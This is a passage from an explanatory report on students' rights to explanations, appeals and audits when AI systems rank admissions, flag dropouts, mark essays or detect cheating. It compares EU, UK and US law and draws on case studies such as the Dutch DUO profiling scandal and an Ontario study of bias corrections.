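The teachers and students in those cases had to sue or complain before their institutions answered for the systems they used. Legislation can bind every college at once, but most new rules that explicitly cover education have not taken effect. The European Union has postponed its main duties for AI in education until December 2027, and rules in Colorado and California start in January 2027. Until then, students mostly depend on older laws about personal data and school records.

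Suppose Nora applies for an economics degree. A model trained on past students' results ranks her 812th of 4,000 applicants. An admissions officer approves offers to the top 500, and Nora gets a rejection that doesn't mention the model. The information she can demand depends on where the college is, and often on what the officer did before he approved the list. He may have glanced at it for ten minutes, or read hundreds of files, including hers, and moved some applicants up.

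### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Under Article 15, Nora can ask the college for the personal data it holds about her, and the college normally has a month to reply. Her rank is personal data, so she should get it whether or not a person made the decision.

An applicant has stronger rights when a decision is fully automated. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A college can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. Even then, she must have safeguards, which normally include the chance to have a person intervene, to give her side and to contest the result. For these decisions,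 Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

If the officer really read Nora's file and could have overruled the model, the decision wasn't solely automated, so the Article 22 safeguards don't apply. On the usual reading, Nora also has no right to an explanation of the model's logic. European regulators have long advised that token human involvement doesn't stop a decision from being solely automated, but this advice doesn't settle what happens when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it.

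In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court observed that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the banks were treated as making decisions, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty to explain it.

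The ruling fits Nora's case closely if an outside vendor ranked the applicants and the officer nearly always follows the vendor's list. It fits less well if the college built the model itself, though the same reasoning would make it hard to dismiss the ranking as mere preparation for the officer's decision. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner quickly compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others.

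The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so the best evidence would be how often officers depart from the list. The ruling would probably not cover the officers in the American admissions experiment, whose decisions barely changed with the score they saw. Nora has no such figures for her college, and she has to find out how the officer used the list before she can know which rights she has.

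If she does qualify, a second ruling sets out what the college must tell her. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that it might help to say how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

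Nora could therefore expect to learn which of her data the model used and how they affected her rank. The college might tell her, for instance, that one grade higher in maths would have put her in the top 500. The vendor can't refuse simply by calling the model a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) explains that the disputed information must go to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. This is close to what Cofone and Strandburg want, since neither the college nor its vendor makes the final decision about secrecy.

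### Which education systems does the AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists four such uses in education, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not.

| Purpose | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting students or assigning them to schools | Evaluating applications to determine who is eligible | A chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements |
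| Evaluating what students have learned | Proposing grades that count towards a final result | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the student uses |
| Choosing a student's level of education | Recommending a beginner or advanced class to teachers | Analysing national trends in what students go on to study |
| Detecting cheating during tests | Monitoring faces and keystrokes in an online exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |

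These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators.

Nora's college would still be using a high-risk system if an officer approved the list, because the guidelines include systems that merely assist admission decisions. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work, such as translating applicants' documents. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means using their data to evaluate or predict something about them. A model that ranks applicants by their likely results almost certainly profiles them.

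A dashboard that predicts absence, like the one used on Ruth, doesn't clearly belong to any of the four categories if its only purpose is to prompt an offer of help. Software that estimates whether AI wrote a student's homework probably falls outside them, by analogy with the plagiarism checker, although it can lead to a misconduct charge.

One of the Commission's exemptions looks doubtful. In its example, a proctor suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving a human activity that is already complete. But the system is evaluating one student's behaviour, which looks a lot like profiling, and a proctor who has asked for confirmation hasn't finished deciding.

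### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider of Nora's ranking model will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. The college will have to tell applicants that it uses the model in decisions about them, and assign competent staff to oversee the model.

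A public college will also have to register its use of the model and carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. The assessment covers who the system will affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it and what the college will do if something goes wrong. The same duty applies to private bodies that provide public services. The college keeps the full assessment and reports the results to a regulator, but the public database should contain a summary. Nora might learn from the summary that the college had considered bias against applicants from certain schools, but she wouldn't learn why she ranked 812th.

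Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 amendments weakened | 2 February 2025 |
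| Article 86 right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but perhaps without effect yet |
| Main duties of providers and colleges for high-risk education systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The delay could last much longer for software colleges already use. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of an admissions model before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design after that date without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private college could keep using an unchanged model indefinitely.

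Article 86 matters most to Nora if the officer did read her file, because it applies even when a person makes the decision, provided the college based that decision on the system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect the person, who must also believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, which include the right to education. The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The research programme AlgoSoc takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first and Article 86 covers the cases the GDPR doesn't.

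It is unclear whether Nora can use Article 86 yet. The amendments postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so the college could argue that no AI system used in education will legally be high-risk until December 2027. Nora could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which has been part of the Act from the start.

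The college probably has the better argument. The amended Act also applies its rules to systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly after the postponed date, except that public authorities have a 2030 deadline. The article on registration raises the same problem, because it is also outside the postponed sections but concerns high-risk systems.

The amendments did give colleges one new power straight away, which is to process sensitive information such as ethnicity to look for bias that could lead to discrimination, where no other data would do. This would make it easier to detect a pattern like the one at St George's, where the application form had no question about race. But the amendments explicitly create no obligation to check for bias.

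### Britain's looser rule on automated decisions

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with new Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules don't apply to decisions made before that date. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

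A British university no longer needs Nora's consent, a contract or a special law to reject her automatically. It must tell her about the decision and let her respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) notes that tighter restrictions remain where a decision involves special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The university would therefore need a stronger justification for a model that used Nora's disability record than for one that used only her grades.

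These safeguards still apply only to solely automated decisions, which the statute defines as those with no "meaningful human involvement". If an officer read Nora's application, that would count as meaningful involvement, but approving 500 names without opening a file probably wouldn't. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Brexit, so she couldn't rely on it to bring a case between these two within the rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the rules, opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

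Either way, Nora can request her personal data. The ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) gave 19 June 2026 as the date from which organisations must have a procedure for data protection complaints. Most universities are also subject to freedom of information law, so she could ask for the selection criteria and any tests of the model, though the university might withhold some of this to protect commercial interests.

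Britain also has a public register of algorithmic tools. Government policy, not statute, requires central departments and certain agencies that deal with the public to publish records explaining how they use such tools. A national exam regulator would probably have to publish a record for a formula like the one used in 2020. Individual schools and universities don't have to publish records, so the register would seldom help a student who wanted to know about a dashboard or an admissions model.

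### Why a rejected American applicant has so few rights

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), the main American law on student records, covers schools and colleges that receive federal education funding. Parents can inspect their child's education records within 45 days of asking, and the right passes to the student when she turns 18 or starts college. The school must also answer reasonable requests to explain the records and consider requests to correct anything inaccurate or misleading.

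Ruth's red marker is probably an education record under FERPA, because the district stores it under her name and shares it among staff. If so, her parents have a right to see it. They could ask what the 71 percent means and point out that the absences followed an operation. But FERPA doesn't require the district to tell them the marker exists, and parents rarely ask to see a prediction they don't know about. FERPA also doesn't clearly require the district to explain how the model works.

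FERPA doesn't help Nora, because it protects only people who are or have been students at the institution. If she had been admitted and enrolled, she could have asked to inspect whatever the college had kept from her admissions file. At a public university, she might be able to get some general documents through a state freedom of information law like the one New York's parents used.

Colorado's new law would give her more. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) explains that the law covers education decisions when technology "materially influences" the outcome. A ranking that an officer approves could easily meet that test. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* reports that an organisation must give notice before using the technology. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the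 decision in plain language, explain what the technology contributed and tell the person how to request technical details. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, she could also correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision.

Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only decisions made from then on. It replaces a 2024 act that never came into force and would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to avoid algorithmic discrimination. In effect, Colorado has replaced a duty to prevent bias with a duty to tell people about the system. EPIC, a privacy group, adds that many organisations are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so Nora couldn't sue under it.

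Even the attorney general may have to wait to enforce the law. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court had suspended enforcement while the AI company xAI challenged the law. The suspension was to last until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company would file only after the state finished writing its detailed rules.

California's privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 that cover decisions about enrolment and educational opportunities. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules provide for notice, information about a system's logic and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out. But they apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. California's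 privacy law generally doesn't cover public or nonprofit colleges, which educate most American students.

| Where Nora applied | If the officer approved the list unread | If he read her file and could overrule the model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Her data, an explanation of the ranking and normally a human review | Her data and, eventually, an explanation under Article 86 |
| United Kingdom | Her data, information about the decision and a chance to contest it before a person | Her data |
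| United States, under FERPA | Nothing | Nothing |
| Colorado from 2027, if the college isn't exempt | Notice, an explanation, corrections and sometimes human review | The same, if the ranking materially influenced the decision |
| California from 2027, at a for-profit college the law covers | Her data, notice, information about the logic and perhaps an opt-out | Her data |

There is a reasonable case for removing some rights when a person is involved, because a reviewer who reads Nora's file carefully already gives her much of what she would get from demanding human intervention. But the reviewer's involvement doesn't explain the ranking to her, and he may have trusted the ranking more than he realises. Rules like Britain's and California's also give a college a reason to add a reviewer whether or not he improves its decisions.

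### Would an explanation help Nora?

Legal scholars disagree about whether these explanations are worth having. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, argue that people who receive automated decisions know far less than those who make them, and need an explanation to challenge a result. They concede that access to information isn't enough by itself, and that the correlations models find are often unsatisfying as reasons. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide on the Austrian social ministry's website, argues that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. If the college had recorded the wrong maths grade for Nora, an explanation might show her the mistake.

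Peter Douglas, a bioethicist, doubts that complex models can provide this protection. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* (2025), he points out that the usual tools for explaining a model only approximate what it does. One of them, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a simpler model to the results. Nora would get an explanation of the simpler model, which may not match the real one. She might waste an appeal on a factor that hardly mattered, or accept a bad decision because the explanation sounded sensible. Douglas would allow fully automated decisions only from models that people can interpret, and he wouldn't automate predictions about human choices, such as whether a student will drop out.

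His objection is strong against a list of the "main factors" behind a complex model's score, but weaker against the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in Dun & Bradstreet. To give that explanation, the college can rerun the model with a different maths grade for Nora and see whether she reaches the top 500. This requires no approximation, although the answer holds only for that model and that year's applicants.

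Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that even a correct explanation of this kind has a hidden drawback. Nora learns what to change but not why it should matter, so she has to take it on authority. If she wants the place badly enough, she will spend a year retaking maths, and whoever chose which change to suggest will have gained power over her. People who follow such advice also make the model's predictions look better, which makes the system harder to reform. Pamuk would prefer public bodies to justify the whole system to citizens in terms they can understand and dispute.

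Colleges told applicants to improve their maths long before they used models, and much of that advice was useful. Pamuk replies that applicants could question a human official and would usually understand the reason for the advice. That seems right when a model relies on something like the season of application, which puzzled the advisers at Centennial, but less so for a maths grade and an economics degree.

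Both critics focus on explaining how a model works. Colorado's law and Article 86 also require an account of what the model contributed to the decision, which is much easier to give accurately. If the college told Nora that nobody had opened any file ranked below 500, she would have a good reason to ask someone to read hers, even though she would learn nothing about the model's logic.

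## Can disclosure and audits reveal a biased system?

Even with a perfect explanation of her rank, Nora couldn't tell whether the college's model was biased. Bias depends on how the model treats whole groups of applicants, and she can see only her own result.

### What each kind of disclosure can show

A college can disclose several things about a system, and they are useful to different people.

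| What the college discloses | What it can show | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether the software follows its stated rules | Programmers and auditors |
| Inputs and weights | Which facts count, and how much | Almost anyone if the formula is short, but only specialists if the model is complex |
| Training data | Whether the model learned from biased decisions or from students unlike the current ones | Auditors, with a summary for the public |
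| Error profile | Which groups have more false alarms or missed students | The public, governors and regulators |
| Outcomes by group | Who gets flagged, admitted or accused | Anyone, though a gap may have an innocent explanation |
| Reasons for one result | Whether the college has a fact about the student wrong | The student and anyone helping her |

*Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. For example, parents in New York needed a computer scientist to interpret their children's lottery numbers.

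### Three harmless-looking inputs

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a formula to score students who claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents. The formula was so short that anyone could have understood it. It gave a score from 0 to 180 based on three factors, with higher scores for vocational students, younger students and those living nearer their parents. Staff used the scores, along with criteria of their own, to choose whom to investigate, sometimes with an unannounced home visit.

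Publishing the formula would have immediately revealed that vocational students got higher scores. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) calls this discrimination by socio-economic status. But the formula didn't mention ethnicity, so reading it wouldn't have shown how it affected students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe or with a parent who was).

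Auditors needed outcomes by group to find that effect, and DUO had no data on migration background. It asked the national statistics office, which supplied totals rounded to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten, so the auditors never saw any individual's background. Ad Valvas reports that the algorithm was twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background high-risk, and that staff picked students with a migration background for home visits 6.2 times more often. The algorithm's scores may have contributed to the gap in home visits, but an audit of the algorithm alone would probably have missed much of the problem.

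*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* tests whether auditors could have found the bias without the national statistics on migration background. Its software repeatedly splits students into clusters to find those with unusually many high-risk labels. In the 2014 data, it found a cluster of about 35,000 students in which 50 percent were labeled high-risk, compared with 19 and 3 percent in the other two clusters. The national statistics then suggested that 41 percent of the students in that cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17 and 10 percent in the others.

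This finding is limited because the software clustered students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores, so the clusters partly reproduced the formula. Without the national statistics, the auditors would have known only that one cluster had many vocational students living near home, which is a reason to investigate but not evidence about ethnicity. The paper acknowledges that the tool can't establish discrimination by itself.

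The auditors also couldn't calculate a full error profile, because DUO had manually checked only 3,179 of the nearly 299,000 students in the paper's data. Nobody knew how often a high-risk label was wrong for the rest.

### Publish the errors first

Cofone and Strandburg would start with the disclosures that are hardest to refuse. The developer of any system that makes important decisions would have to calculate an error profile. The institution would have to publish it, along with outcomes by group, the method for estimating errors, and how well the data represent the people being scored. None of this shows a student how to manipulate a score or a competitor how to copy the model.

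Cofone and Strandburg treat an institution's claim that it has no error profile as a warning in itself, and suggest that policymakers might ban the system until the developer provides one. When nobody knows the right answers, as at DUO, a marked difference in outcomes between groups can be enough to require an explanation.

The system's errors determine what the institution must do next. If a system makes few mistakes of either kind in any group, the institution has little reason to suspect its design, and the vendor has its best case for protecting a trade secret. Gaming is also unlikely to be a problem, because a very accurate measure is usually hard to manipulate. If a system makes many mistakes of both kinds, the institution should have to justify using it at all. It may be acceptable as a rough first sort when a careful review follows, but neither trade secrets nor gaming is a persuasive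 excuse for secrecy, because the system has little worth copying and gaming can hardly make its decisions much worse.

Many systems will fall between these extremes, and in those cases Cofone and Strandburg look for two patterns. A system may make far more errors of one kind than the other. Its errors may also differ between groups, either in total or in kind, as when one group mostly gets undeserved benefits while another mostly gets undeserved harm. Either pattern creates a rebuttable presumption, which means the institution must justify the errors or disclose more. A college might reasonably reply that it accepts many false alarms because an unnecessary offer of tutoring does little harm.

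### A system that is 85 percent accurate for everyone

Suppose a college buys an early warning system that predicts which new students will drop out, and offers tutoring to those it flags. The vendor advertises that the system is 85 percent accurate for both day and evening students. A test on past students confirms this.

| | Day students | Evening students |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 600 | 400 |
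| Students who drop out | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged students | 150 | 60 |
| Missed students | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 70 | 10 |
| Predictions that prove right | 85% | 85% |

The system misses half of the evening students who drop out, but only a fifth of the day students who do. Different base rates can produce different error rates, as earlier examples showed. But a group that drops out more often would normally get more flags, and the evening students get fewer. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the college would now have to explain why.

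When the college asks, the vendor admits that it trained the model only on day students. That answer is already useful to the public and gives competitors nothing valuable. The college then hires an auditor, who signs a confidentiality agreement and tests the model with altered records. She finds that frequent log-ins to the course website greatly reduce a student's predicted risk. Log-in frequency is a reasonably good predictor for day students, but evening students do most of their coursework online and log in often even when they are failing.

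The college publishes her finding but withholds the exact weight on log-ins, because a student who knew it could log in just often enough to avoid a flag and a call from an adviser. A regulator or court could still see the weight. Cofone and Strandburg consider public disclosure ideal, but would limit disclosure to audiences like these when full publication would do real harm. They also warn that intermediaries have their own interests, so it matters who pays the auditor.

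Error profiles can also mislead. If tutoring keeps 30 of the correctly flagged day students in college, they will appear as false alarms in the next year's figures, so the predictions will look worse as the tutoring improves. The college could avoid this by testing the model on records from before the tutoring began.

Cofone and Strandburg also go too far when they write that it's reasonable to consider a system unbiased if two groups have the same error profile. The screening program at St George's would probably have passed that test if its errors had been measured against the decisions of the biased panel it copied. Unequal error profiles are a good reason to ask questions about a system, but those questions are still worth asking when the profiles are equal.

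### Six corrections from outside the model

Finding unequal errors doesn't help much if the vendor won't let the college change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records to test what a college could do in that position. The records came from the public college in Ontario where McConvey and Guha had interviewed staff.

The researchers couldn't experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a model of the same general type, which combined many decision trees. It used information available at enrolment to predict whether students would complete their programmes within the allowed time. They then treated the model as sealed, so they could adjust its predictions using its probabilities, students' groups and past outcomes, but couldn't inspect its workings or retrain it. One correction also used the college's other student data to build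 a stand-in model.

Six published methods, with some adaptations, were tested on 42,138 students whose records had not been used to build the model or set up the corrections.

| Correction | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Moves a single cutoff for everyone | Changed little and missed slightly more students |
| Decoupled classifiers | Readjusts the probabilities separately for each group | Changed 23 predictions when applied to age and none for gender or residency |
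| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions to favour a group it treats as disadvantaged | Widened the gap in predicted success between domestic and international students |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions with a high "bias score" | Nearly equalised false alarms for men and women but missed far more students |
| Bias mitigation | Uses a stand-in model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group | Widened the residency gap and changed nothing for gender |
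| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a separate cutoff for each group so that about half of its members count as likely to succeed | Flagged about half of all students |

Flagging half the students treats groups equally, but at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term and could no longer use the flag to decide whom to see first.

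The gender result shows how a correction can look successful while making a system much less useful. Before the correction, the model wrongly predicted that 3.4 percent of the women who succeeded would struggle, compared with 6.9 percent of the men. Afterwards, both figures were 0.5 percent or less. But the share of struggling students whom the model missed rose from 56 to 84 percent for women and from 41 to 73 percent for men. In the paper, these missed students are "false positives", because a "positive" is a student whom the model predicts will succeed.

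The correction removed false alarms largely by flagging fewer people. The share of women flagged fell from 12 to 4 percent, and the share of men from 23 to 9 percent. Overall accuracy fell only from about 84 to 79 percent, a drop that might not have worried anyone.

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where a dashboard shows groups becoming more equal while the errors that students and advisers face stay the same or get worse. They don't mean that anyone intends to deceive. A college that published only its chosen fairness measure could announce a success. The full error profile that Cofone and Strandburg want would also show the students the system missed.

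### When the smaller group isn't the disadvantaged one

Two of the corrections, reject option and bias mitigation, require one group to be designated as disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues used the smallest group for both. For residency, that group was international students, although the model already predicted success for 92 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of domestic students.

Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 96 percent. The paper describes this as favouring the already advantaged group. That is true of the predictions, but a student who needs help doesn't benefit from being predicted to succeed. The share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56 to 77 percent.

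The effect of reject option is similarly ambiguous. It lowered the predicted success rate for domestic students to 71 percent, which widened the gap. But the share of struggling domestic students it missed also fell from 44 to 38 percent, while the false alarm rate for domestic students rose from 8 to 12 percent. Whether these changes hurt domestic students depends on whether flagged students get tutoring or are stigmatized.

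The researchers then tried defining the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest predicted success rate. Bias mitigation changed nothing under this rule, but the reject option worked better.

| After calibration and after the repaired reject option | Domestic, before | Domestic, after | International, before | International, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to succeed | 76% | 79% | 92% | 88% |
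| Missed, as a share of students who did not succeed | 44% | 50% | 56% | 46% |
| False alarms, as a share of students who succeeded | 8% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

The gap in predicted success fell from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, and both error rates became much more similar between groups. But the published rates imply that the system missed roughly 500 more struggling domestic students while finding roughly 280 more struggling international students. A college should know about this trade-off before deciding whether to accept it.

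Even a full error profile gives little information about very small groups. The test included 42 students in a category that combined non-binary students with those whose gender was unknown. The model raised false alarms for a third of those who succeeded, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 57 percent.

### What the Ontario results can't show

McConvey and colleagues did not compare their replacement with the vendor's predictions, so the exact figures may not apply to the real system. They also counted students as failing whether they failed courses, transferred elsewhere or ran out of money. They had no data on race or disability, and they examined only one characteristic at a time.

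The researchers also didn't test what full access to the model would have changed. It might have allowed better corrections, but some of the conflict would have remained because the groups had different success rates. Some of the worst results came from the researchers' own choices in adapting the methods, such as using group size to identify disadvantage. They argue that vendor control leaves colleges unable to detect or override such mistakes. Yet they detected the group-size mistake using predictions, outcomes and group labels, which a college could have without full access to the model.

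The study is therefore fairly encouraging about disclosure but discouraging about repair. A college that cannot inspect its model can still learn a good deal about which students the model serves poorly, as long as the college records the outcomes and has someone who can analyse them.

### Contracts, audits, registers and impact assessments

A college can demand information most easily before it pays. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that require vendors to describe their training data and choice of inputs, and to allow regular audits whose results go to student representatives. The contracts would also give the college a remedy if disparities passed an agreed limit, and a right to retrain the model when circumstances changed.

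Colleges may struggle to get such terms. A few companies dominate the market, and many public bodies lack staff who can evaluate a vendor's claims. Some software arrives through cheap subscriptions or donations that bypass the usual review. Even a contractual right to audit may be of little use if the vendor doesn't cooperate. A college could set a more modest condition by requiring the vendor to provide an error profile for the college's own past students, which its staff could check against their records. There is little evidence yet on whether any of these terms make education systems fairer.

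Independent auditors can look further than the college's own staff, but only if they are given the data. The DUO paper notes that auditors often face restricted access and disagreement about which measure of fairness to use, and that institutions don't always have to publish the results. A confidential audit might help a conscientious college fix a problem, but students can't use it to challenge a college that is reluctant to do so.

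A public register solves the more basic problem of people not knowing that a system exists. It would have helped the professor at Centennial who could only guess which systems the college used. But an entry listing DUO's three inputs would have looked harmless. Registers would be much more useful for finding bias if each entry included outcomes by group and, where possible, an error profile.

In an impact assessment, an institution considers possible harm before it starts using a system. DUO apparently needed one, since Amnesty International found that the developers had relied on "experiences" and "common sense", and that DUO never evaluated the system's possible unintended effects. But people guided by the same common sense might have written an assessment that found no problem. Checking the results after a year would have been a better test of their assumptions. As with registers, there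 is little evidence that assessments have changed decisions in education.

### Seeing a problem without the power to fix it

Ananny and Crawford object in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes treat seeing a system as equivalent to knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The Ontario study supports their objection, because the researchers could see which students the model missed, but most of their corrections changed little or moved the errors around.

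Over the years, DUO's own employees and students' lawyers raised concerns about possible bias, and DUO didn't investigate them properly. Secrecy made it harder for students to challenge the agency's decisions, but it wasn't the only obstacle, because some of the people who noticed a problem had no power to stop it.

The education minister halted DUO's fraud-check system in June 2023, after journalists reported that the checks seemed to target students with a migration background, and commissioned outside research. The government apologised when the results appeared in March 2024. That October, a court cancelled a decision against one student because DUO had selected the student using a discriminatory profile. In November, the minister announced that the government would reverse all decisions based on the system. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory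 fraud checks* puts the cost at €61 million.

This is the clearest example of an audit helping to change outcomes in education, although with only one case, its effect can't be separated from that of the journalists, the court and earlier Dutch scandals over profiling. According to Ad Valvas, the audit provided the first hard figures on students' migration backgrounds, where earlier evidence had come from surnames and estimates.

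But the remedy has been slow. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reported in April 2026 that the government had accepted liability for the damage students suffered, and that the compensation process may last until 2030. Two months later, according to Cursor's *State Commission*, a government commission recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling in their services altogether.

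Ananny and Crawford's objection is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, but it doesn't justify less disclosure. In the DUO case, the minister had the power to act throughout but used it only after the problem became public. Cofone and Strandburg's shift in the burden of justification would help by making an institution answer for bad figures without waiting for a scandal. This would work only if a regulator or court could stop the institution from using the system when it had no good answer.

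Sometimes the institution already has enough power to help. The college with the evening students can't retrain its vendor's model, but it can offer every evening student a meeting with an adviser without the vendor's permission.

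## Can a student contest an AI-generated mark or accusation?

Offering every evening student a meeting helps a group that a system serves badly, but an individual student with a wrong mark or an unfounded accusation of cheating needs an appeal.

Suppose Mina, a psychology student who learned English as a teenager, gets 58 out of 100 for an essay that a language model marked. A month later, an AI-writing detector labels her next essay "92% AI", and her university opens a misconduct case.

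### What an appeal needs

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that government agencies had automated decisions about matters such as welfare benefits without keeping the earlier protections. She wanted each system to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision. She also wanted agencies to warn hearing officers that computers make mistakes, and to require officers who relied on a computer's result to explain why.

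*Conceptualising Contestability* analyses 65 responses to the Australian government's 2019 draft principles for AI ethics. Most respondents wanted roughly the process that already exists for human decisions. The person learns that there has been a decision and that she can challenge it, receives an explanation, asks for a review and gets a new decision. None described in detail how she would ask for the review. Several wanted groups to be able to bring joint claims, since an AI system is more likely to harm people as members of a group than as individuals, and joint claims are easier to afford. Most responses came from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what the people affected want.

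These proposals suggest six requirements for Mina's two cases.

| Requirement | For her mark | For the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That a model marked the essay, and how to appeal | Which passages are in question, and what the university thinks she did |
| Reasons | How the essay met or missed the marking criteria | Why the university believes she cheated, apart from the program's score |
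| Evidence | The model's version, instructions and full output | The program's report and its known error rates |
| A reviewer who can disagree | An academic with the time to mark the essay afresh and the power to change the mark | A panel that is free to dismiss the case |
| A useful deadline | Before the mark affects her degree | Before the case delays her results or costs her a job |
| A remedy for others | Re-marking essays affected by the same fault | Reopening cases that relied on the same program |

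Missing a single requirement can make an appeal fail. In 2020, students in England could appeal but generally could not challenge their teachers' rankings, so no reviewer could have moved Amira up to third place.

Mina may also need someone to help her. For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, and concluded that their ability to contest a decision depended heavily on officials and third parties. At a university, a students' union adviser could give that help. In a separate experiment, Yurrita Semperena found that explanations and appeal mechanisms made automated decisions seem fairer. That is a reason to offer them, but it is also worth asking how many appeals succeed, because a process that never changes a result might still reassure people.

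### How closely do language models agree with human markers?

In OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led team compared AI marks with the official marks of 761 psychology essays that students at three English universities had volunteered. The team tried 27 sets of instructions on each of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and combined the three models' marks. British universities sort marks into classes, with a First usually starting at 70.

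| University | Essays | AI and human marks in the same class | Average gap between marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 |

By one measure, agreement at Cambridge was close to the level expected between two human markers, but it was clearly lower at the other two universities. The researchers chose the best instructions using a fifth of the same essays, so these figures may slightly overstate agreement. A university that read only the Cambridge result could badly misjudge how well the models would mark its own students' essays.

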